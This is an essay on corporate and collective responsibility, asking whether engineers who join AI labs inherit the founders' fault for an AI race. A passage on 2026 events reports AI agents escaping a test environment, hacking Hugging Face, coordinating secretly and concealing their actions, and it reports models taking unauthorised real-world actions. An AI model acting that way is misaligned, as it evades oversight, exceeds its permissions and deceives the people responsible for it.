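Diamantis (2019), in *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law*, tries to identify what a company must keep to remain the same offender. He starts from the principle that courts should punish only the person who committed the crime. Human offenders are usually easy to identify because their fingerprints and faces last. Companies are more like the ship of Theseus, the ancient puzzle about a ship whose crew replaces its planks one by one until none of the originals are left. A company can replace its owners, staff, name, headquarters and line of business, and courts must still decide whether it is the company that committed the crime.

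His answer depends on Aristotle's distinction between accidental traits, which a thing can lose while remaining the same thing, and essential ones, which it cannot. He draws on psychology experiments suggesting that people treat as essential the deeper features that drive a thing's behaviour, especially those they consider good or bad. In one study, participants were told about a school in Nazi Germany that had taught Nazi ideology. They were more likely to judge that it had become a different school if it switched to ordinary academic subjects than if only its administration changed.

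Diamantis infers that the essential trait of a criminal company is whatever feature of the organisation caused its crime. A court would therefore proceed in two steps:

1. It would identify the feature that produced the crime, such as a bad culture or a gap in compliance.
2. It would find out whether the company now in the dock still has that feature, or inherited it from the company that committed the crime.

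If the feature has gone, so has the liability to punishment.

*Successor Identity* illustrates this with an invented bank, "Fells Wargo", whose staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank sells its wealth-management division to another bank, renames itself "Fells Wargo Re-Established" and forces out its chief executive. Investigators trace the fraud to a sales culture in which managers pushed branch staff to open eight accounts for every customer. The new name does not change that culture, and removing one executive is unlikely to change it much, so the renamed bank remains liable. But if the culture never reached the wealth-management division, the buyer of that division is not liable, though under current American law it might be.

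Staff turnover rarely helps a company on this test, because new employees adapt to the procedures and culture they find. Diamantis makes an exception for the rare case in which one person's influence caused the misconduct, when dismissing that person may be enough. He thinks shareholders matter even less, since in a large company they seldom affect how employees behave.

Reform can also be partial. He imagines a bank that failed to report large cash transactions because its tellers were badly trained, its branches did not share information and its compliance staff took money laundering lightly. If the bank fixes only one or two of these defects, a court could reduce its punishment in proportion.

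One objection is that a company could commit a crime, keep the profits and then reform. Diamantis replies that it could do this only once, because a company that had truly reformed would no longer be disposed to do it again, and that individual offenders would still face prosecution. But once may be enough if the gain is large. A lab that raced to a dominant position and then became careful would have little reason to race again. His test covers only punishment and leaves restitution to victims in place, so a reformed company could lose the blame and still have a duty to repair the harm.

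Diamantis relies on the psychological evidence more than it warrants. Someone may agree that a school which drops Nazi ideology is "not the same school" and still think it owes its former pupils an apology. Most people would also say that a burglar who reforms is still the man who committed the burglaries, even if they admire the change. Diamantis answers that we sometimes accept "I'm a different person now" as a moral reply, and that we can inspect a company's procedures more easily than a person's character. This is a good argument for treating reformed companies leniently, but a weaker one for thinking they are literally different companies.

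### What would a racing lab have to change?

On Diamantis's approach, the question is which features of Thornbury led its founders to enter the race. Its funding may have depended on being near the front. Or perhaps nobody with safety concerns had the power to stop anything, and everyone assumed that somebody else would build whatever Thornbury didn't.

Most of this could easily outlast the founders. If Thornbury's original defect was letting competitors set its pace, its use of the race to excuse its next model is evidence that the defect remains. A lab can't easily argue that rivals leave it no choice about its current model and also that it no longer lets rivals decide.

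A defender of the new management could reply that these are different defects. In 2021 nobody was forcing Thornbury to enter the race, and the founders chose to speed it up. In 2026 its managers may only be responding to a race they dislike. The test would be what Thornbury does when the pressure drops, for example if it finds itself six months ahead. If it spends the time on safeguards, the willingness to speed up the race without being forced has probably gone, but if it uses the lead to get further ahead, that willingness has survived under new people.

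Thornbury's founding fault would lapse, then, only if the company had rules about dangerous models that held even when a rival was about to launch, people with the authority to enforce those rules against the chief executive, and investors who could tolerate second place. Above all, it would need to have given up an advantage at least once, since a policy that has never required a sacrifice is weak evidence of reform. A lab that met some of these conditions would bear less of the original blame.

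Thornbury is in a harder position than Diamantis's banks. The banks had defects that interfered with their proper business, which could continue once they had fixed them. At a racing lab, keeping up with rivals is close to being the business. To reform fully, the lab would have to stop racing, and it would then have little use for the race excuse.

### Three reorganisations

OpenAI was founded as a non-profit in 2015. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it and took a stake of about a quarter in it. Sam Altman remained chief executive. This is an easy case under the American rule or a test of economic continuity, because the same business carried on with much the same people.

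Diamantis's test gives the same answer unless the restructuring changed how OpenAI decides what to train and release. The new form gives directors a legal reason to consider the public, which could matter in a close decision. But OpenAI also gave investors ordinary shares in place of capped returns, which does nothing to weaken the commercial reasons for keeping up. Before the restructuring, a board committee could already delay a release on safety grounds. On balance, the change looks more like a new legal form and a new division of ownership than the kind of reform Diamantis has in mind.

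In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, which had started in London in 2010. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, led DeepMind before and after the sale. A company remains the same legal person when its shares are sold, so any fault in DeepMind's founding stayed with DeepMind. Google did not take on that fault merely by becoming the owner, although under the American rule it would have if it had merged DeepMind into itself.

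The more important change came in April 2023, when Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would speed up the company's progress in AI. Diamantis allows that a careful buyer can reform a careless company by imposing its own procedures, and presumably a buyer can also make a company worse. If the merger tied DeepMind's research more closely to competition over products, part of the fault would belong to Google from 2023 rather than to the three founders in 2010.

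Control of xAI has hardly changed. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, when the race was well under way, and he remained in charge after SpaceX, his rocket company, took it over in February 2026. If his influence drove xAI to race, even Diamantis's exception for a single dominant person would not apply, because he never left.

If xAI survives the takeover as a subsidiary of SpaceX, its record stays with the subsidiary. If SpaceX absorbed it completely, the American rule would hold the whole company responsible for any crimes xAI had committed. Diamantis would first look for the trait that caused those crimes. In his Fells Wargo example, a buyer that acquires a clean division isn't blamed, but SpaceX acquired the business that was racing. It would escape blame only if its own practices had replaced xAI's.

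After a complete merger with xAI, an engineer who joined SpaceX in 2019 to design rocket valves would work for a company that, if the critics are right, shares the blame for the AI race and could not cite the race as though others had started it. Whether she is at fault is a separate question. She has trained no models, and xAI did not exist when she took the job. A critic who wants to blame her must find something she did or explain how belonging to a company could make her answerable for its past.

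## Can a person answer for what a group did before he joined it?

After the Second World War, Germans had to work out what each of them owed for crimes that most of them had not committed. The philosopher Karl Jaspers addressed this question in lectures soon after the surrender. He thought people kept getting confused because they used the word "guilt" for several different things.

For Jaspers, a person bears moral guilt only for what he did himself, including under orders, and it is a matter for his own conscience. Every citizen bears political liability for what the state did, even if he opposed the government. This liability leads to reparations and a loss of political power, but it implies nothing about anyone's character. Jaspers thought it nonsense to accuse a whole people of a crime or a moral failing. He still held this view in *The Criminal State and German Responsibility*, a later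 conversation with the journalist Rudolf Augstein. He said that everyone in Nazi Germany could have known that the state was criminal, but most people never made this clear to themselves, and in most of their cases he spoke "only of political liability".

Jaspers admitted that he felt something like shared responsibility for what other Germans had done, and even for the guilt of their fathers, though he granted that reason could refute the feeling. He compared it to people wanting to make amends when a relative has hurt someone, although they owe nothing.

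### Liability can pass to someone else, but guilt cannot

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg similarly argued in *Collective Responsibility* (1968; Russian translation *Коллективная ответственность*, 2025) that liability can pass from one person to another but guilt never does, because guilt consists in a person's own deliberate breach of a rule. Ordinarily, he wrote, a person is liable for a harm only if he contributed to it, he was at fault, and his fault caused the harm. The law sometimes drops the requirement of fault, which lets liability pass to someone else. A company that insures an employer against a dishonest clerk must pay if the clerk steals money, and an employer must compensate people whom his staff injure, even if he chose and supervised the staff well.

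The political theorist Hannah Arendt agreed. In *Collective Responsibility* (1987), her reply to Feinberg, she wrote that guilt "always singles out; it is strictly personal". She added that the cry "We are all guilty" had sounded noble in post-war Germany but had helped to shield the people who really were guilty.

There is an apparent exception when one person brings about another's act. *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg 2023) notes that many people would accept that the first person can then be to blame for it. But an engineer who joins Thornbury in 2026 cannot have brought about a decision made in 2021. Even if the founders went ahead only because they expected people like her to come and work for them, she had done nothing to encourage that expectation.

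Feinberg thought that only some people could fairly be held liable without fault. He described the early English system in which neighbours stood surety for one another, and each paid a fine if one failed to answer a criminal charge. He thought this was reasonable for its time, because the neighbours were close, had some control over each other and knew the rule in advance. It would fail in a society where people come and go quickly. People come and go quickly at an AI lab too, and recruits have no control over what its founders did years earlier.

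Likewise, under Britain's Partnership Act 1890, someone who becomes a partner in an existing firm does not, merely by joining, become liable to its creditors for anything the firm did before then. It would be odd to treat a salaried engineer more harshly than a partner.

None of this clears the company. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* sets out Feinberg's classification, which includes a case in which a group is at fault but the fault does not divide among its members. If Thornbury is a group agent, its founding fault could be of this kind. In *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, the philosopher Marion Smiley holds that such moral responsibility belongs to the group itself and cannot be divided among the members. The company's blame therefore gives no reason to blame the engineer, though it may give her a reason to bear some of the cost.

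### Miller's mob and Miller's polluting firm

The British political philosopher David Miller tried to show why members should bear such burdens. His book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) offers two models of shared responsibility. Steinhoff (2014) quotes them at length and argues against them in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*.

Miller's first model is a mob that rampages through a neighbourhood. Some rioters smash windows, others shout threats, and others run alongside and cheer. They have a common outlook, and each contributes to something that is certain to do damage. It may be impossible to say how much of the damage each rioter caused, so Miller would make each pay an equal share of the repair costs.

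The second model is an employee-controlled firm that dumps chemicals in a river. Some members propose a cleaner but more expensive process, but the majority votes to keep the existing one. Miller thinks the dissenters must help pay for the clean-up, because they draw their income from the firm and had a fair chance to influence its decisions. He does not think it would generally be right to blame or punish them.

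Neither model, as it stands, covers someone who joins later. Someone who moves into the neighbourhood the next morning was not in the mob, and the dissenters already belonged to the firm when it polluted the river. Miller extends responsibility to past acts by applying his models to nations. According to a Carnegie Council review of the book, he holds that a nation's present members can be responsible for past injustices because nations have a shared history and inherit many of the benefits of what earlier generations did. Amighetti and Nuti (2015) report that philosophers who write about historical injustice increasingly treat collective agents, such as nations, as the ones responsible, rather than asking whether responsibility passes to the wrongdoers' descendants. On this approach, newcomers cannot escape responsibility simply by pointing out that their grandparents lived somewhere else.

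Some of Miller's critics doubt that his models extend this far. Ulaş (2011), in *Miller's models and their applicability to nations*, argues that the larger a group is, the vaguer its common outlook becomes, until it is too vague to cause anything. He also thinks the analogy between a nation and an employee-led business fails. Thornbury is at least a business, and its staff probably share more of a purpose than the citizens of France do, but its employees do not control it. The engineer has no vote, so she lacks one of the two things that made it fair to charge Miller's dissenters. The outside director has one vote in seven, so her position is more like theirs, but only for decisions the board makes after she arrives.

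### The individualist objection

Individualists think the whole idea of collective responsibility is a mistake. Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, considered it an especially certain principle of ethics that nobody can be responsible, in the proper ethical sense, for what someone else does. Narveson (2002), in *Collective responsibility*, argues that only individuals bear responsibility, and that any claim about a group must reduce to claims about particular people.

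Steinhoff uses examples to argue that Miller is wrong. If nobody can tell which of two identical twins committed a murder, it does not follow that both are liable. Likewise, if nobody can determine each rioter's share of the damage, it does not follow that the shares are equal. He challenges the model of the firm with the example of a taxi passenger who gives the driver directions at every corner. Both benefit from the trip and influence the route, but if the driver hits a pedestrian, the passenger owes the pedestrian nothing. He also imagines Wong, who enjoys his club's Sunday outings and has voted in vain to expel a member who keeps starting bar fights, and who does not owe damages to the people this member hits.

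The point about the twins seems right, and it applies even more strongly to a lab, where records usually show who worked on what and when. The other examples prove less than Steinhoff thinks. The passenger doesn't gain from the accident, nor does Wong from the fights, but everyone in Miller's firm has a higher income because the firm dumps its waste instead of paying to treat it. So Steinhoff shows that benefiting from an activity that happens to harm someone is not enough to make a person answerable, but he leaves open whether it matters when the benefit comes from the harm itself. A racing lab is more like the polluting firm if its shares are valuable because of its head start.

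Holly Lawford-Smith defends a narrower individualism in *Not in Their Name* (2019). She accepts that a state can be an agent, but argues that ordinary citizens are not members of that agent and so are not generally to blame for what it does. Its members are the government and the officials who carry out its decisions. This argument does little to clear an engineer at Thornbury of blame, because she is more like an official than a citizen.

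### Taking part, being a part, and moral taint

In *Complicity* (2000), the American philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that someone is accountable for what a group does if she intends to do her part in it, even if the result would have been the same without her. This lets an individualist hold people responsible for more than the difference they made. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which so many airmen took part that hardly any of them individually affected the outcome.

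This is a serious problem for an engineer who says that Thornbury would have trained its model anyway. But it does not make her responsible for the founding, because nobody can intend to take part in something that is already over. An airman who joined his squadron in March 1945, for example, did not take part in the bombing of Dresden the month before. A critic could answer that racing is one long project, which the founders began and the engineer has joined. That may be true, but she would then be answerable only for the part she helps with. The judges drew a similar line when they sentenced Olivia Brandford.

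In *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023), Stephanie Collins treats an organisation as a material thing with its members as parts, and asks how they are implicated when it does wrong. On a view like hers, an engineer who joins an AI lab becomes part of the thing that started the race. But a thing's parts do not all share its history. For example, a plank fitted to a ship last week was not involved in a collision the ship had last year.

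Other philosophers consider something milder than guilt. Anthony Appiah, in *Racism and Moral Pollution* (1987), and Marina Oshana, in *Moral Taint* (2006), discuss the idea that a person's connection with wrongdoers can stain her morally even if she did nothing wrong herself. A woman who learns that her family's money came from the slave trade may feel that she has to do something about it, if only to say publicly that it was wrong. It would be strange to blame her, but also to tell her that the discovery has nothing to do with her.

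Feinberg thinks people feel shame on behalf of others only where they already feel solidarity with them. His account is more down to earth than talk of stains, which can sound like superstition. He felt no shame for the slave traders of the seventeenth century, because sharing a skin colour with them did not make him feel connected to them. On that account, taint would depend on how far the engineer identifies with Thornbury. If she says "we" when she talks about its early successes, she can hardly distance herself from what the founders told their backers.

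### What an immigrant takes on

Suppose a Chilean dentist named Carla settles in New Zealand in 2026. Since the 1990s, the New Zealand government has paid settlements to Māori groups for land it confiscated in the nineteenth century and for other breaches of an 1840 treaty. Some of Carla's taxes will go towards these payments. If she asked for a discount because she had only just arrived, few people would think she deserved one. Her taxes will also help pay the interest on government bonds issued before she came, but nobody thinks this makes her the borrower.

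That seems to be the right model. The state owes the debt, and Carla owes her taxes to the state. Jaspers's political liability works in much the same way and involves no guilt.

Carla and her neighbour both pay because they live under the government that owes the money. Carla knew the country's history when she chose to move there, but her duty doesn't come from that choice. Suppose that her neighbour's great-grandfather farmed confiscated land, and that the neighbour has never lived anywhere else. If the duty came from choosing the country, Carla would owe more than he does, which seems backwards.

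Philosophers have proposed other grounds, and Dinsmore reviews several of them in *Collective Responsibility and the Responsibility to Protect*. Farid Abdel-Nour argues that someone who takes pride in a nation's achievements makes its history partly her own, and so becomes responsible for whatever brought those achievements about. Feinberg, too, mentions the immigrant who is proud of the American way of life. Abdel-Nour's proposal applies to a kind of hypocrisy that is also common in companies, where new staff boast of an early lead but disclaim the methods that won it. But it excuses anyone who is modest or indifferent, and it is hard to believe that Carla would owe less if she took less pride in New Zealand.

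John Parrish instead bases citizens' responsibility on the state acting in their name, giving them benefits and letting them take part in its decisions. He considers an American who voted against the Bush administration less responsible for the Iraq war than one who voted for it, but more responsible than a French citizen who supported the war. This is plausible for what a state does while a person belongs to it, but not for what it did before, because the New Zealand government of the 1860s did not act in Carla's name.

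Accepting a job resembles immigration in that the newcomer enters an organisation with a past and begins to share in what it has. If a court ordered Thornbury to compensate people whom its early models had harmed, the money would come out of funds that might have paid for the engineer's bonus. She could not reasonably complain that the company should have paid her first. Yet the comparison is poor in several respects, and they do not all help her:

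- Carla has to live under some government, and moving again would be expensive and painful. Nobody has to work at a racing lab, and the engineer could easily leave.
- Carla can eventually vote on what her country does about its past. The engineer has no say over what Thornbury does.
- The tax office has to collect Carla's share of the settlements from her. Thornbury can pay its debts out of company money, so there may be nothing left for the engineer to pay personally.

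The biggest difference is in the work each newcomer came to do. Carla fixes teeth, while the engineer writes code for Thornbury's next model. If New Zealand were still confiscating land and Carla had come to survey it, critics would not need a theory of inherited responsibility to object to her.

### A recruit who profits from the head start

Carla's case does not depend on whether she has gained from the confiscations. The engineer's case may be different, because Thornbury pays her partly in shares, and the race is one reason they are worth so much.

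Suppose Thornbury offers her $600,000 a year, half of it in shares, while a lab that never raced offers $400,000. The head start accounts for at most $200,000 of her annual pay, and probably less, because some of the difference may compensate for longer hours or a riskier employer. If she receives the shares at a fair price, that price already includes the value of the head start, so that gain has gone to the people who owned the company while the lead was growing, and she is exchanging her labour for what is left. If the shares then double because Thornbury stays ahead, she profits from racing that happened while she worked there, and she cannot attribute all of that to the founders.

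Someone who joins a lab later may owe something for what she gains from the founders' wrong, even if she isn't to blame for it. For example, if a nephew inherits a watch and later learns that his uncle stole it, nobody should blame him for having worn it. But he ought to give it back, and he does wrong himself if he keeps it once he knows.

The engineer's position is stronger than the nephew's in that she gives something for her shares, while he got his watch for nothing. But she knew where the money came from before she accepted it, which weakens her position. There is also nobody to whom she could return the shares. If the critics are right, the founders' race put almost everyone at greater risk, but nobody can claim that her shares used to be his. At most, she has a duty to put some of the gain towards reducing the danger or compensating people whom it harms. She should also not oppose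 Thornbury doing the same.

Other reasons to help with repair do not depend on profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* discusses whether a harm should be remedied by whoever caused it or by whoever is most able to prevent it. The engineer may well be able to help, since she understands the models and works next to the people who build them. But an outside expert with the same skills would have the same duty, so the engineer would not be inheriting hers from anyone. Kelly (2018), in *Reparative Justice*, suggests that someone can be enough at fault to bear part of the cost of repair without being fully culpable. That might describe a recruit who took the money and deliberately avoided asking where it came from, though the fault would then be her own.

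### Can someone owe repair and still have an excuse?

If the engineer does owe something for the founders' conduct, a critic of the labs might conclude that she can no longer use the race to excuse her own work in 2026, because she cannot accept the founders' obligations and still cite their race in her defence.

A person can owe compensation for a harm he was fully justified in causing. Miller's own example is a driver who damages a parked car while rushing someone to hospital. The driver did nothing wrong, and may have acted admirably, but he still owes the owner for the damage. Steinhoff, who rejects most of Miller's theory, accepts this and points out that the law often treats necessity the same way. Since the driver's debt leaves his justification intact, it is hard to see how a debt the engineer merely inherited could weaken her defence.

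The same is true of excuses. Jaspers, writing about terror, compared Nazi Germany to a prison. He thought Germans were politically liable for getting into it, but once the gates had shut, anyone judging them had to ask what they could still have done. He also pointed out that fifteen million foreign workers had kept the German war economy going just as German workers had, and that there was no more evidence of sabotage by the foreigners than by the Germans. If a German and a Pole worked in the same factory under the same guards, fear excused them equally, even though only the German had to help pay reparations after the war.

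A similar pair of cases can test the claim about labs. Imagine a second company, Marlow, which is also racing in 2026 but whose founders did nothing to start the race, because a government agency set the company up when it was already under way. Thornbury and Marlow each hire an engineer from the same doctoral programme. The two women know the same facts, write similar code for equally dangerous models and have the same alternatives. If a lost excuse passed from founders to staff, Marlow's engineer could cite the pressure of the race and Thornbury's could not, although they had done the same thing for the same reasons. It seems much more natural to say that they are equally to blame or equally excused, and that Thornbury's engineer may owe more towards repair. The same problem arose with Robinson's neighbours, who burn the same field to stop the same fire.

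The critic has a better argument if the inherited duty is to stop racing and not just to pay. Some duties limit which excuses a person can offer. A firefighter cannot refuse to enter a burning house merely because it is frightening, though a passer-by can. Similarly, someone with a duty to take Thornbury out of the race could hardly use the race as an excuse for keeping it in.

But the engineer can only take herself out of the race, not Thornbury, and Marlow's engineer can do the same. The chief executive has some power to withdraw the company, but that power comes with his office, and he would have it whoever had founded Thornbury. It is also unclear why the engineer would have a special duty to stop, since Miller's arguments, even if they succeed, support a duty to share costs.

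The engineer may lose the standing to complain. When someone from Thornbury says that the race left no choice, listeners can reasonably find it somewhat hypocritical, and moral taint is a reasonable name for what bothers them. But the excuse can still be true. Whether she had a choice depends on what else she could have done, not on who founded the company.

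## When is joining a racing lab itself a fault?

The engineer accepted Thornbury's job offer before she wrote any code for the company. If later joiners commit a fresh fault, many of them commit it when they accept the job, and there are many such joiners. Anthropic had about 1,000 employees in November 2024 and reported around 5,300 when it filed to go public, according to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. At least four in five of the 5,300 must have joined after that November.

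### Four questions for a recruit

English judges developed the voluntary association rule for gangs, but most of their reasoning also fits someone who is deciding whether to take a job. For a recruit, it comes down to four questions:

1. Was she free to turn the job down?
2. What pressure could a reasonable person who knew what she knew have foreseen on the day she accepted?
3. Was her later act the kind of thing that this pressure was likely to demand?
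4. Did she have a way out before she did it?

Joining a racing lab is a fault if the person joined freely and could have foreseen both the pressure she would face and the kind of act she would commit under it. In that case, she cannot use the pressure to excuse the act. If she couldn't have foreseen them, she may still be at fault for staying once she found out, provided she could have left.

The kind of act a defendant could expect to be pressured into doesn't matter in current English law, because the Lords in *Hasan* asked only whether threats of violence were foreseeable. A similar test would be too harsh on employees. Almost every job brings some foreseeable pressure, such as a deadline or a difficult client, so anyone who took such a job would have no excuse for anything she did under pressure. The Lords also wanted to discourage people from associating with known criminals, and there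 is no similar reason to discourage people from having jobs. The Court of Appeal's narrower test in the same case, based on the sort of crime the defendant could expect, suits a recruit better.

Suppose the engineer joins Thornbury expecting it to hurry its safety tests whenever a rival is about to launch. If she later helps hurry one, she cannot say the pressure surprised her. But suppose a manager threatens to ruin her career unless she hides a serious accident from a regulator. She had no particular reason to expect that when she joined, so she keeps whatever excuse she has for giving in.

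Most recruits are free to say no. Amodei writes that he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, which he could hardly do regularly unless many of them had other offers. Others with the relevant skills have stayed out altogether, as the title of Frazier's *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) shows.

Amodei's account also weakens the common reply that one recruit's decision makes no difference. He says that once a few candidates had given the same reason for choosing Anthropic, rivals almost always became more interested in the practice those candidates had cited. If labs pay that much attention to why people join, they presumably also notice when people refuse.

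### Joining in 2016, 2021 and 2026

In 2016, DeepMind and OpenAI were the two obvious places to apply for someone who wanted to build general-purpose AI. Google had owned DeepMind for two years. OpenAI was a few months old, and its founders had announced it as a non-profit that would share its research and would not need to make money. Specialists were already discussing the danger of a race. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described how competing developers might neglect safety for fear of being overtaken. But this was still a theory about the future, and there was not yet a chatbot market for developers to compete in.

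A reasonable recruit in 2016 could have foreseen that the technology might become dangerous, but she could not easily have foreseen that a rival's launch date would one day decide how long her employer tested a model. So joining was not a fault, even if the founders were already thinking about the competition. In 2015 Sam Altman had written privately to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public only years later, when the two men were in litigation. If recruits inherited the founders' fault, it would count against everyone who joined OpenAI in 2016, but under the test it counts only against those who knew or should have known about it.

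By 2021 the signs of a race were much clearer. OpenAI had written in its 2018 charter that it worried the final stages of development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. In 2019 it had created a for-profit arm and taken a billion dollars from Microsoft, and in 2020 it had begun selling access to GPT-3, its largest language model. Several of its senior staff then left and founded Anthropic. A recruit could see that there were several well-funded competitors, and could read OpenAI's own warning about a race.

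She could not yet see a contest over products, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. She might have predicted some haste, but she would have needed unusual foresight to predict that a lab would train a model over its own safety staff's objections and then defend the decision by pointing to its rivals. For most people who joined in 2021, joining was at most a minor fault. The exceptions are people with inside knowledge, since the test takes account of what each recruit actually knew. Someone who had spent two years inside a lab, or who had heard Thornbury's founders tell their backers that a new competitor would make everyone hurry, should have expected the race.

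Between 2021 and 2026 the labs also gave recruits reasons to feel reassured. Anthropic published its promise to pause in September 2023. Someone who joined while that promise stood could reasonably believe the company would resist the pressure to race when it mattered most, even if the promise later turned out to be empty.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. This changed a great deal for recruits, because Anthropic had now said publicly that competition could be a reason to carry on anyway, which is the kind of act that competitive pressure might demand. If the company with the strongest reputation for caution would not promise to stop by itself, people applying to labs with weaker reputations had little reason to expect those labs to do so.

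The danger became more concrete that summer. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to NDTV's *"OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World"* (2026), investigators found that the agents belonged to a group of around 1,200 that had coordinated secretly, and that many had tried to hide what they had done. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions in the real world during tests.

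At the end of July, employees across the industry signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026) counts more than 1,000 signatories, while Nolan gives more than 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to the Greek news site Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, they said that industry and government might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, and warned that any company that tried to do this alone would face intense competitive pressure.

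After July, then, a recruit could learn about the pressure from the people who were under it. The statement is good evidence for the company's plea, since it suggests that labs do find it hard to slow down alone. But it doesn't support the personal plea of someone who reads it in August and starts work in September. The test also removes the excuse from colleagues who did not sign, because they should have known the same things. It would be unfair if only the signers lost it, since they at least tried to reduce the pressure.

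In 2026, the month of joining matters as well as the year. A recruit who joined Anthropic in January could still rely on the promise. By October, when Aleksander Madry returned to OpenAI five months after resigning, anyone who joined a frontier lab had the whole record to consider. La Nación's *"Prioridad central": un exjefe de Seguridad de OpenAI vuelve a la compañía* (2026) reports that Madry said he went back because AI progress had entered a different regime since he left.

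### An employer that starts to race later

Someone who joined in 2016 may be blameless for joining and still have worked at a racing lab for years. Under the voluntary association rule, staying can count against a person as much as joining. As a rough rule, once it would be a fault to join, current employees have a reasonable time to object and find other work, after which staying is also a fault.

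This is hard to judge because a lab rarely changes in a day. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left in the late summer of 2026. His *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) describes a company that was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. He lists the promise to pause among the safety policies that gave way to competition. At each stage, an employee could tell herself that little had changed since the year before.

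Zarkesh thinks the people around him made this harder to see. Anthropic's staff had a motive to think badly of OpenAI, because a kinder view of their competitors would have made their own speed harder to justify. He says he did not recognise how much of his own reasoning had been motivated until he left. He also credits the company with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work. So his letter doesn't prove that everyone who stayed was deceiving herself, but it does suggest that employees are poor judges of when their own company has gone too far. That is a reason to ask what a reasonable outsider would have concluded.

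An employee who finds that her lab has started racing does not have to resign immediately. She may be able to change its policy, and it would be odd to blame her for trying. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to a military contract rather than to the race, but his case shows how long such an attempt can reasonably take. According to NDTV, he reportedly gathered more than 250 colleagues behind a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. Google went ahead with the deal, and he announced his resignation in July 2026. Once a company has heard and rejected an objection, an employee who goes on doing the work she objected to can no longer say she is still trying to persuade it.

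Objecting from inside is also risky. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been warning colleagues about new model designs that might be harder to monitor. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation. Whoever is right, other employees may reasonably have become more nervous about speaking up. That partly excuses silence, but it is a weak excuse for continuing to train the models, since someone who fears dismissal for objecting could also leave.

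### Jacob Coxon

The best-known resignation of 2026 was Jacob Coxon's. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because he thought it was more cautious. On 8 September he announced that he had resigned. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

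He said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they must therefore do it themselves. He considered Anthropic's safety efforts genuine, but he argued that no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed humans unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together.

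In an interview published as *Scoop*, Mills (2026) said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify going faster.

Coxon's word "locked" suggests that the staff cannot leave, but he goes on to describe a belief about rivals. If the belief is true, it may justify what Anthropic does. If it is false, the staff have made a mistake, though perhaps an understandable one. Either way, it doesn't force any particular researcher to come to work, as Coxon showed by leaving. His phrase therefore describes the company's defense and doesn't excuse his former colleagues individually.

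Coxon seems to have seen this too. He ended his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, by asking researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down and tell themselves that it was happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions. "It's happening anyway" is an individual employee's version of the race excuse.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than ten per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.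 These replies support Coxon's description of the race and make it very hard for people in such positions to claim ignorance.

Other replies were less friendly. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do. That is a little unfair, because Coxon had called for the labs to coordinate their pace and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. In any case, a person can be right to leave without having a plan for everyone else. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* expressed surprise that he had attracted so much attention with old news, and reported that he acknowledged he was revealing no secrets. That admission is especially useful for the test, because if an insider's warning contained nothing new, an outsider could have known most of it before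 applying to a lab.

Coxon's own record is mixed on the four questions. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he must have joined in about May 2026, after the company dropped its promise. He already had a job, and after more than two years at OpenAI he could foresee the pressure better than almost any other recruit. If joining a racing lab is a fault, this was one, although he was moving from a lab he thought careless to one he thought careful. He then left quickly, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested and become his.

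He kept his shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *"I Like Money, Bro"* reports that at Stanford in November he agreed that they were "blood money" and said that he liked money. He also said he was not sure he had been right to leave and might go back. A few days later, The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports, he promised to donate the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations. His case shows that resigning stops a person's contribution to a lab but leaves open what they should do with the money they earned there. It does not affect whether his warning was correct.

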